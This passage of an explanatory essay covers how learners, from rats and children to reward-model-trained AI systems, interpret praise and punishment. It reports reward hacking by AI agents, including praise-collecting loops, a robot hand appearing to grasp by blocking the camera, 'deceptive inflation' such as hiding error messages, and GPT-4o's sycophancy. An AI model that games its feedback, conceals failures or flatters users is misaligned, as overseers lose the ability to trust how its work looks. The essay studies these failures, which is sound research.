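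Players still learned better from frequent, mild losses than from rare, severe ones. Those who had experienced rare losses were also more likely to end up in the compulsive group, so rare punishment seems to have made the explanation less effective. An owner who overlooks nine offences and then shouts about the tenth might do better to comment mildly each time.

It is unclear how far these results apply outside the game. Gavan McNally, one of the researchers, told UNSW that real life is more random than the game and that he doesn't believe people are so inflexible. The attacks also cause losses without expressing anyone's disapproval, whereas a person who is scolded can try to work out what the other person meant.

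### Repeating the experiment across countries and after six months

The early studies used Australian psychology students, most of them young women. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, repeated the third experiment with 267 people aged 18 to 63 from 24 countries. They found the same groups, with 70 sensitive, 126 unaware and 71 compulsive players. Players again learned less from rare, severe losses than from frequent, mild ones. People over 50 were more likely than others to be compulsive.

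Zeng and colleagues also tested whether players kept clicking the pirates' planet out of habit. After each round, they asked players how they had divided their clicks between the planets and which division would have earned the most points. Players in all three groups knew how they had divided their clicks and thought their division was close to the best one, so the compulsive players had chosen their strategy deliberately. Even when the message made them think worse of the pirates' planet, the division they considered best changed surprisingly little.

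The researchers write in *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, their own account of the study, that they had disagreed about whether the groups reflected lasting differences between people or just luck. To find out, they invited the players back after six months, and 128 of those who returned passed the same checks. The game again assigned the colours, positions and ships at random, so remembering which planet had been dangerous did not help.

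Most of the returning players fell into the same group as before. The earlier result predicted this better than questionnaires about flexible thinking, habits and drinking did, but by one statistical measure it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. Zeng and colleagues call the differences "trait-like", which seems fair as long as readers don't take it to mean fixed.

The retest also shows a limit to what the explanation taught. Six months earlier, every player had learned that one planet attracted pirates and the other did not. A player who remembered this could have tried each planet separately for a while and watched which ships came. But most of the players who needed the message at the retest had also needed it the first time. The explanation had apparently corrected one of their mistaken beliefs without making them better at finding causes for themselves.

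Researchers outside the original team have since found the same three groups. *Assessing Punishment Sensitivity with a Novel Conditioned Punishment Task* (Mrkonja, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with a larger sample than any single experiment in the 2023 paper. In a fuller summary, Mrkonja and colleagues give the sample size as 188 and say they added a further round to make the groups easier to interpret.

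They found no significant link between a player's group and symptoms of depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive behaviour or problem drinking. Earlier papers had suggested that the game might help explain addiction and other harmful behaviour. The sample was not clinical, so a link might still appear among patients. For now, the game provides better evidence about how people learn from losses than about who is likely to develop a disorder.

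### When punishment comes late

In their first 2023 experiment, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues varied the time between a click and the ship it summoned. The pirates' planet was equally hard to identify with gaps of 0, 1.5 and 3 seconds, although they had expected longer gaps to make it harder.

This is weak evidence that delay doesn't matter. In every group, the attack came six seconds after the ship appeared, so the total delay between click and loss ranged only from 6 to 9 seconds. The ship also stayed on the screen for most of that time, so a player who connected the planet with the ship didn't have to keep the click in mind until the points disappeared.

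Delay can matter more when nothing connects the punishment to the action. In experiments with rats, Cohen (1968) varied both the strength of a shock for pressing a lever and the time between the press and the shock. A later shock generally did less to stop the rats from pressing. This fits the eligibility trace, since a rat that keeps moving after pressing the lever takes other actions that it could associate with the shock.

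### Whether a reason makes up for the delay

An adult can tell a child what a punishment is for. Parke (1969), in *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring*, tested whether explaining this makes late punishment more effective. Young schoolboys chose between pairs of toys, and a loud buzzer sounded when they went for the more attractive one. The buzzer sounded for some boys as they reached for the toy, and for others only once they had picked it up.

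Some of the boys heard only that they shouldn't touch certain toys. Others heard that they shouldn't touch them because the toys might break. The experimenter then left each boy alone with the toys while a hidden observer recorded whether he touched the forbidden ones.

Early punishment worked better than late punishment when it came without a reason. When the boys were given a reason, the timing made much less difference, and they touched the toys less overall. *Intensity of Punishment, Timing of Punishment, and Cognitive Structure as Determinants of Response Inhibition* (Cheyne and Walters, 1969) also found that a reason made timing less important.

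A reason may help by identifying the offence, so the child doesn't have to infer it from the timing. But even the boys who heard no reason knew that some toys were forbidden. Those who heard one also learned that the toys could break, and a boy might leave a toy alone to avoid breaking it, whether or not he expects another buzzer. The overall drop in touching suggests that the reason did more than make up for the delay.

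The owner can take only limited reassurance from these results. The late buzzer sounded a few seconds after the boy reached for the toy, whereas she scolded the robot hours after it threw away her notes. A reason can in principle connect a punishment to an action after any delay, if it names the action and the learner remembers that action, but these experiments didn't test delays of hours.

### The diaries of 40 mothers

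Parents' own records give some idea of what happens at home. In a study from the 1990s, Robert Larzelere and colleagues asked 40 mothers of toddlers to keep diaries of misbehaviour and of how they responded. The researchers then looked at how long it took for the same kind of misbehaviour to happen again. For fighting, the averages were:

| Mother's response | Waking hours until the next fight |
|---|---|
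| Punishment with reasoning | 20.0 |
| Punishment alone | 9.3 |
| Reasoning alone | 8.8 |

When a mother combined punishment with reasoning, the average break before the next fight was about twice as long as after either response alone. We would expect this if punishment gives a toddler a motive to stop and reasoning identifies what to stop doing. The result also suggests that an explanation without a consequence may have little effect on a child of that age, but the three averages don't show how soon the next fight would have come if the mother had done nothing.

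The main difficulty is that the mothers chose how to respond. A mother may be more likely to combine punishment with reasoning when she has time and the child is calm enough to listen, and a calm child may be slower to start another fight anyway. Mothers who often combine the two may also supervise their children more closely or have children who fight less. Any of these differences could lengthen the break even if the response itself had no effect.

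The diaries also don't show what the children learned. A toddler who goes 20 hours without fighting may have understood that hitting hurts, may only have become wary of hitting while his mother is nearby, or may have had nobody to fight with. An experiment that assigned the mothers' responses at random could address the first difficulty, though a mother who has just pulled two toddlers apart may not be willing to follow the assignment.

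## What the person giving feedback means by it

Giving a reason for a punishment works partly because the child learns what the adult means by it. People usually praise and blame without giving a reason, so the learner has to assume something about what the feedback is for.

The robot could treat its owner's feedback as a quantity to maximise, so that praise is worth having and scoldings are worth avoiding for their own sake, as food and shocks are for a rat. Or it could treat feedback as a sign of which behaviour its owner wants. These two readings often lead to the same behaviour, but suppose the owner moves abroad and will never find out what happened to the notes she left behind. A robot that only wants to avoid scoldings has no reason to keep the notes, but one that aims to do what she wants, and has learned that she wants them kept, does have a reason.

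### A formula for each reading

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, described both kinds of learner mathematically and tested which kind people's feedback suits. A learner that maximises feedback gives each action the value

Q(s, a) = f₀ + max E[ γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … ]

Here f₀ is the feedback on taking action a in situation s, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on later actions. E is the average over anything the learner can't predict, and γ is the discount factor. The "max" means the learner expects to act later in whatever way brings the most approval. In each situation, it takes the action with the highest value.

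A learner that treats feedback as a sign considers many possible *target policies*, each a complete account of what the teacher might want it to do. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each one is:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

π* is a target policy, and h is the record of what the learner has done and how the teacher responded. P(π*) is the probability the learner gave that policy before any feedback. Each of the other terms is the probability of one response if π* is what the teacher wants, so f₁ is now the response to the first action on record. The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the simplest version, the teacher usually rewards actions that match the target policy and punishes those that don't. The learner then takes the action most likely to be right, given all the policies it still considers possible.

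If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners do the same thing. To tell the two readings apart, Ho and colleagues needed a task in which the learner takes several steps and can return to where it started.

### The dog on the garden path

Suppose someone wants her dog to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flower beds, and gives it a biscuit for each step towards the house. The dog will learn the route if it takes the biscuits as a sign that it is going the right way. But if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it can do better by repeatedly walking towards the house and going back, never going in because that would end the supply. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

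Ho and colleagues designed a game on a three-by-three grid. A dog starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right. With a teacher who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, the dog earns 4 points on this route. But the dog can also go up, up and right, then down through two garden tiles, and left to the start. The teacher rewards four of these moves, including the one out of the garden, and punishes two, so the dog gains 2 points each lap.

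Whether a dog that maximises reward should prefer the laps depends on its discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of going straight to the house | Value of doing laps forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.53 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 4.09 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 34.01 |

The teacher could remove the cycle by giving smaller rewards for steps along the path or harsher punishments for leaving it. She could also reward the dog only for reaching the house, but a dog looking for signs would then learn little about the route.

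In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 39 people train 24 virtual dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step in the game. People responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of these responses to nothing. For instance, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept being scolded twice in order to be praised four times.

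Thirty-six of the 39 people gave feedback containing at least one cycle that a dog could exploit, even by their own account of what dogs like. The lap through the garden earned the dog +1.20 on average. A follow-up with 80 people tested whether this depended on the kind of feedback. Thirty-six of the 40 people who could use only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, produced a cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold or praise.

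Most people taught in one of two styles. Fifteen rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, which Ho and colleagues call action-signalling. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path and punished steps into the garden, whichever way the dog was heading, which Ho and colleagues call state training. The other eight fell into smaller groups. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), found only one person whose feedback followed the pattern for a learner that maximises reward.

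State training is even easier to exploit, since the dog only has to walk back and forth on the path. It also causes trouble for a learner that looks for signs, because these teachers praised steps away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to recognise paths and gardens as kinds of place. The robot's owner might praise it for being careful around her desk while it puts her notes in the wrong drawer. If the robot assumes she is judging each action, it will conclude that it chose the right drawer.

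### What people do when the learner exploits them

People might reward each correct step only to get the dog started, and stop once it has learned. In a second pair of experiments, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. People did reduce their rewards as it improved. The lap still earned +0.67 on average after two perfect days, but +0.19 after seven, which was not clearly different from zero. Even then, people were still rewarding the steps along the path.

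Three further experiments, each with 180 people, used learners that responded to the feedback. Each teacher had ten game days of up to ten steps. Four of the six learning programs maximised reward, and two inferred the target policy. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the target policy consistently went into the house. The other four kept collecting praise on the path.

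Simulated teachers could train every program in the time allowed by giving a large reward for arriving and punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path. But the human teachers didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any faster when a learner exploited them. In one experiment, they gave larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, even though those programs were the best at exploiting rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

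These experiments show that ordinary feedback is badly suited to a learner that maximises it. They are weaker evidence that people mean their feedback as communication, because a teacher who meant the rewards as incentives, but failed to foresee the cycle or didn't know how to stop it, would give much the same feedback. Designers face the same risk either way, since a robot that maximises approval may get it in a way its owner never intended.

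Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue for the communicative reading from cases in which people keep following a lesson after the praise ends. A mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, which the student doesn't much like at first. Years later the mentor no longer reads his work, but the student still writes that way because he has come to find it satisfying. If he had only been after the praise, he should have stopped, as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and some people in his position surely do go back to long sentences.

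### TAMER

Ten years before these experiments with dogs, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a learner that treats approval as a direct label on behaviour. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead before judging it, so the agent doesn't need to add up the approval it might get later.

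TAMER has to work out which action the trainer was judging, because people take a moment to react. It uses a probability distribution for the delay, and gives each recent action credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

credit = ∫ p(x) dx, from the action's end to its start

Here x is the time before the key press and p(x) is the probability density of that delay. In one test, Knox and Stone's agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If an action has just ended when the trainer presses a key, that action gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. An eligibility trace would have given the most credit to the latest action.

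The agent then updates its prediction of the trainer's approval, Ĥ(s, a). In the versions that Knox and Stone tested, it does this in much the same way as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It chooses the action with the highest predicted approval now:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

This is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. A dog standing next to the house would compare approval for going in with disapproval for stepping into the garden, and go in. But if its teacher used state training and praised every step on the path equally, the dog could still wander back and forth.

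Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In their third training run, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game by the third game. The four published methods in Knox and Stone's main comparison cleared at most five by that point, but two of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

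Another 19 people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a steep hill. For the first five attempts, their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for good results over 20 attempts. The standard program then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

TAMER was thus a quick way to pass on what a person already knew, and its learned model of approval resembles the reward models that developers now train for language models. TAMER would suit the robot's owner less well, because she is out all day. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work.

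### When ignoring later approval fails

Knox and Stone later found that every earlier system for learning from human approval had discounted future reward unusually heavily. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they attribute this to people's generosity with praise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts. The group included eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

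With so much praise available, a learner that looks far ahead will probably find a cycle of actions that earns more praise than criticism. If the cycle brings an average of 0.5 a step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying in it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. Reaching the goal ends the game, so a trainer would have to make reaching it worth about 50 too.

Knox and Stone tested this by having people train a simulated robot over the internet to find water in a small maze. The robot reached the water less often at higher discount factors. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received more praise relative to disapproval than those that did. One trainer complained that the robot hardly responded to praise and that only punishment worked.

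A short-sighted robot avoids this problem, but its trainer has to teach it every step. It learns which way to turn at each point, but not that the aim is to reach the water. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried to combine foresight with human praise. They changed the task so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, where it could keep earning praise. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 then did about as well as more short-sighted ones.

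The difference appeared when Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way to the water. One of the 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 did, and none with lower discount factors did. When Knox and Stone started the robots from ten places off the usual route, 18 of the 19 reached the water from all ten. This result is less clear, because those 19 robots may have explored these places more during training.

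The far-sighted robots had an advantage because the maze had only 30 squares. They could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between steps, which is impossible for a household robot. Knox and Stone also tried a method that mostly considers nearby squares, as programs for larger problems have to. Robots using this method took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that considered every square, probably because praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, which still had a value of 0.

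### Praise that fades as the learner improves

An owner may praise her robot the first time it leaves her notes alone and say nothing the hundredth time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards in this way and designed TAMER so that newer judgements could gradually replace older ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, made this the basis of a learning method called COACH. They treat feedback as a judgement of the action's advantage, or how it compares with what the learner currently does. Suppose that throwing the notes away is worth −1 and leaving them is worth 0:

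| How often the robot throws notes away | Feedback when it leaves them | Feedback when it throws them away |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% of the time | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% of the time | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The owner wants the same thing throughout, but her praise fades and her scoldings get harsher as the robot improves. If the robot took the fading praise to mean that she no longer cared about the notes, it would be wrong.

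COACH uses each judgement f to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The term with ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing, so the owner can stop praising a good habit without the robot losing it.

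Ho and colleagues' experiments with the improving dog partly support this account. In the longer experiment, people's rewards for correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day. But after a week of perfect performance the rewards still averaged roughly 0.4, even though the advantage of a step the dog always takes is 0. People may adjust their feedback to the learner's progress, but less than COACH assumes, perhaps because they also praise to encourage or to be polite.

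### What silence means

Most of what a learner does gets no response, so a small change in how it interprets silence can have a large effect. The original TAMER learns nothing from silence because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent is already good enough. In later maze experiments, Knox and Stone updated the agent at every step, which treats silence as a judgement of 0. A 0 works as mild disapproval from a trainer who only praises, because the learner will prefer actions that were praised, and as approval from one who only scolds.

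Loftin and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, let the meaning of silence depend on the trainer's habits. Some trainers mostly praise good actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly correct mistakes and take good actions for granted. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by P(silence | right) / P(silence | wrong). With some invented figures, this gives:

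| Trainer's habit | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Effect of silence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly corrects | 90% | 30% | multiplied by 3 |
| Mostly praises | 30% | 90% | divided by 3 |
| Comments on both equally | 50% | 50% | none |

The learner can estimate these habits while learning the task. If the robot already knows that it should water the plants, and its owner never mentions them, it has some evidence that she takes good work for granted. Her silence about the flyers then suggests that it handled those correctly too.

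This works only for things she has noticed, so the robot should wait until she has had a chance to look in the bin before treating her silence as permission.

### Angry, biased and mistaken critics

To use the communicative formula, the learner must know how someone who wanted a given policy would respond. If the person's feedback also depends on her mood, interests or luck, the learner can badly misjudge which policy she wants.

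Suppose the owner scolds the robot for 90% of real offences. She also scolds it for 5% of harmless actions on ordinary days, and for 60% after a bad day at work. A scolding then multiplies the odds that the robot did something wrong by 18 on an ordinary day, but by only 1.5 after a bad one. If the robot can't tell which sort of day she has had, and one day in five is bad, a scolding multiplies the odds by about 5.6. If an offence and a harmless action were equally likely beforehand, the scolding also raises the probability that she has had a bad day from 20% to 28%.

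*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) applies the same idea to people who see an authority punish someone. In this account, observers judge how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher at the same time. A severe punishment can therefore make observers disagree more, because those who trust the authority may take it as evidence of a serious offence, while those who already suspect bias may take it as further evidence of bias.

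People also consider what the person giving feedback knows. Ho and colleagues cite studies by Meyer and others on the "praise/criticism paradox". When learners thought a teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know it, this reversed. One explanation is that a teacher who praises someone for an easy task seems to expect little of them, while one who criticises them seems to think they could do better.

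If punishment mainly carries a message, it shouldn't have to hurt. Sarin and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones. These expectations may differ from how well punishment actually works. A message also changes nothing if the recipient doesn't care what the punisher wants. Punishment can still influence that person as an incentive, as long as they connect it with what they did.

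A self-interested critic may communicate clearly. Suppose the owner's flatmate wants the desk for himself and thanks the robot whenever it clears her notes away. The robot can correctly infer what he wants, but it can't use the formula to decide whether to do it. Bias is harder to detect. If the owner blames the robot for everything that goes missing and never suspects the cat, each scolding looks like a response to a real offence. The robot would need other evidence, such as a record of where it had been that day.

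People also blame others for bad luck. Suppose the robot stacks the notes neatly by the window, and on one day in ten the wind blows them out. If the owner scolds the robot whenever notes disappear, she is judging the result, not the stacking. A robot that assumes she judges each action would wrongly conclude that she dislikes neat stacks, although it might be right to avoid the window.

In this case, a robot that averages its feedback may do better, but only if she also comments on the good days. If she thanks it nine times and scolds it once, the average is +0.8. If she says nothing on the nine good days, the average is −0.1. Leaving the notes scattered then looks like the better choice, because it gets no feedback and so scores 0.

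Disagreement between critics causes a different problem. Suppose the owner scolds the robot for throwing away flyers, and her partner praises it for this equally often. A robot that maximises feedback adds these up, gets 0 and becomes indifferent to whether it throws flyers away. A robot that assumes the household has a single target policy does no better, because the praise and the scoldings cancel out. It may conclude that the feedback is unreliable, even though each person has been consistent. If it infers a separate policy for each person, it can learn what each of them wants, but it still has to decide what to do with a flyer addressed to both.

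## When a learned model of approval picks the wrong feature

The robot's owner can judge only a fraction of what it does, and nobody could read everything a language model writes during training. So developers often train a reward model on the judgements people do give and use its predictions as the reward for everything else. The policy then learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, which may differ from what people approve of.

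### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the procedure. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. The program finds the reward function that best explains these choices, trains the agent on it, and shows the person more pairs, selecting those where its estimate is most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

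Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the scores of two clips or answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If a score is a weighted sum of features, each choice changes the weights like this:

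Δw(feature) = α × (1 − P) × (amount in the chosen clip − amount in the rejected clip)

P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice before the adjustment, and α is the learning rate. As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the features share one error, 1 − P, but a feature equally present in both clips gets no credit. Reward models for language models have far more weights, most of which don't correspond to a named feature, but developers fit them on the same principle.

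Suppose the owner compares clips of her desk after the robot has tidied it. The reward model has two features, the number of handwritten notes on the desk and the number of sheets of paper. In these clips every sheet is a note, so the two numbers are always equal. If she picks the desk with one more note 73% of the time, the weights on the two features will add up to about 1. Both weights start at zero and always change by the same amount, so each ends up at about 0.5. More clips of this kind can't show which feature she cares about, just as more scoldings for notes on the desk couldn't show whether the handwriting or the desk was the cause.

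The robot now looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Keeping five notes on the desk scores 5. If the robot also piles a 500-sheet packet of printer paper on top of them, it scores 255, and if it loses the notes while doing so, it still scores 250. The owner never saw a desk like this when she was comparing clips, so none of her choices count against it. Even with a weight of only 0.05 per sheet, the packet would add 25 points, five times the score for keeping all her notes. Because the robot favours whatever raises the score most, even a small mistaken weight can matter a great deal when the policy can increase that feature almost without limit.

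### Tien and colleagues' simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in three main tasks. A jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and another robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers knew the true reward for each task and used it to label pairs of attempts, and later to check how well the trained policies had done. They got attempts of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random some of the time. In the largest data set, 324 attempts gave 52,326 pairs.

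The reward model's input included every feature that the true reward depended on, along with irrelevant ones. For the reaching arm, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force at the joints. Eight of the 13 input numbers, which gave the angles and speeds of the joints and the target's coordinates, were irrelevant.

On pairs it had not met before, the reward model picked the better attempt 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

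| Task | Reward used in training | Predicted reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward had the higher predicted reward and the lower true reward, so policy training had worked and the fault was in what the reward model had learned. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, in which the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it.

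The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, attempts with faster joints had a slightly higher reward on average, so the model had given speed a small positive weight. The spinning was far faster than anything in that data, so even a small weight produced a large score. When the researchers removed the irrelevant features, performance improved greatly, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in.

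Removing irrelevant features didn't help with the feeding task, because the main mistake involved a feature that did matter. In most training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it in one direction nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head.

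Scratching was even harder. A proper scratch requires contact near the itch, some movement since the last contact and not too much force. The reward model received all of this information but did not learn to combine it, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. It did much better once the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

### Mistaken and missing information

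Tien and colleagues also simulated several kinds of imperfect judge. One chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the worse attempt. Others gave less weight to the start of an attempt, skipped pairs where both attempts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. These imperfections made the resulting policies much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on validation pairs stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

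This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' proof that a person's occasional mistakes reveal how strongly she prefers one thing to another, because the proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible kind of behaviour. The simulated judges compared a limited range of attempts, and even a small share of wrong answers (under 3% for the random judge) did damage. Giving the reward model more of the random judge's answers seemed to increase the damage.

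To test the effect of hidden information, the researchers removed the data about the food from the feeding task. The success rate of policies trained on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without this data. The failures therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what counted as feeding when the data was missing.

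Two obvious remedies failed. The first was to penalise the policy for straying from the kinds of behaviour in the training data, as estimated by a separate neural network. The policy learned to exploit this network too, and performance got worse. The second was to collect new comparisons from the policy as it learned and retrain the reward model on them, for 50 rounds. This should have supplied contrast cases such as spinning arms, but the policies still did poorly. Tien and colleagues describe this test as preliminary, so better-chosen comparisons might still help.

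### Ranking attempts instead of comparing pairs

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to choose the comparisons more carefully. They built six tasks in small grid worlds, each with a misleading feature. In three of them, the agent had to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which rippled when the agent moved and settled when it stopped. Still water was a reliable sign of success in attempts where the agent went straight to the goal and stayed there, but the agent could produce it by stopping anywhere.

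The IMPEC method keeps a list of attempts ranked from best to worst. To choose the next attempt to add, it estimates which one's rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It then collects comparisons until it finds that attempt's place in the list. If 63 attempts are already ranked, six well-chosen comparisons are enough to place another, and its place implies how it compares with all 63.

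With the same number of questions, the agent's average return in a version of the task with lava was 17.7, compared with 8.7 under the standard method. It was also clearly higher in three other tasks, but hardly changed in the remaining two. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how often each method learned the misleading goal outright. They ran each method only five times per task and call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". They also warn that the new method may be sensitive to wrong answers. This seems likely, because one wrong answer early in the search could put an attempt in the wrong half of the list and so create dozens of false comparisons.

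Researchers have since found the same kind of mistake in the much larger reward models used for language models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites reward models that favour long answers, particular formatting or agreement with the user, because good answers in the training data often have these features. A language model trained on such a reward can learn to write longer answers that are no better.

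### Judges who see only part of what happened

A reward model can also be wrong because the judge it learned from was wrong. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to position itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. According to OpenAI, the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

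*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory of such cases. It assumes that a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the behaviour by how good it was on average given that belief. If the developer ignores this and fits an ordinary reward model, the reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to the person, and the policy optimises that.

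Suppose the robot sometimes tears one of the owner's notes while filing it. It can leave the torn note on her desk, which she values at −1, or hide it in the bin, which she would value at −2 if she knew. She values a day on which nothing was torn at +1. When she sees no torn note, she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing was torn and a 10% chance that the robot hid one. She therefore values seeing no torn note at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2), or 0.7. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she will prefer this to seeing a torn note on her desk about 85% of the time, so her feedback will favor hiding torn notes. To teach the robot not to hide them, she would have to think, when she saw no torn note, that there was more than a two-thirds chance that the robot had hidden one.

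Lang and colleagues use a similar example in which an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages if this fails. They define the person's *overestimation error* as

max(0, how good the behaviour looks − how good it was)

and the underestimation error the other way round. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with a reference policy, it increases the average overestimation error and looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation error but does worse in reality. An example of overjustification would be a robot that interrupts the owner's work every few minutes to show her that her notes are safe. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

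Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks as good as possible but isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look the best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person and that she chooses between behaviours according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

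Even a developer who knew exactly what the person saw and believed could only partly correct for it. When the software installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The developer can therefore infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the person's choices, and a learned reward could still favour suppressing the messages. In four small tests with a simulated judge, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

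### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Millions of people rate ChatGPT's answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though they may have no way of checking those answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on these ratings. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This eagerness to please is usually called *sycophancy*.

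OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of why an update made the model sycophantic, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more sycophantic.

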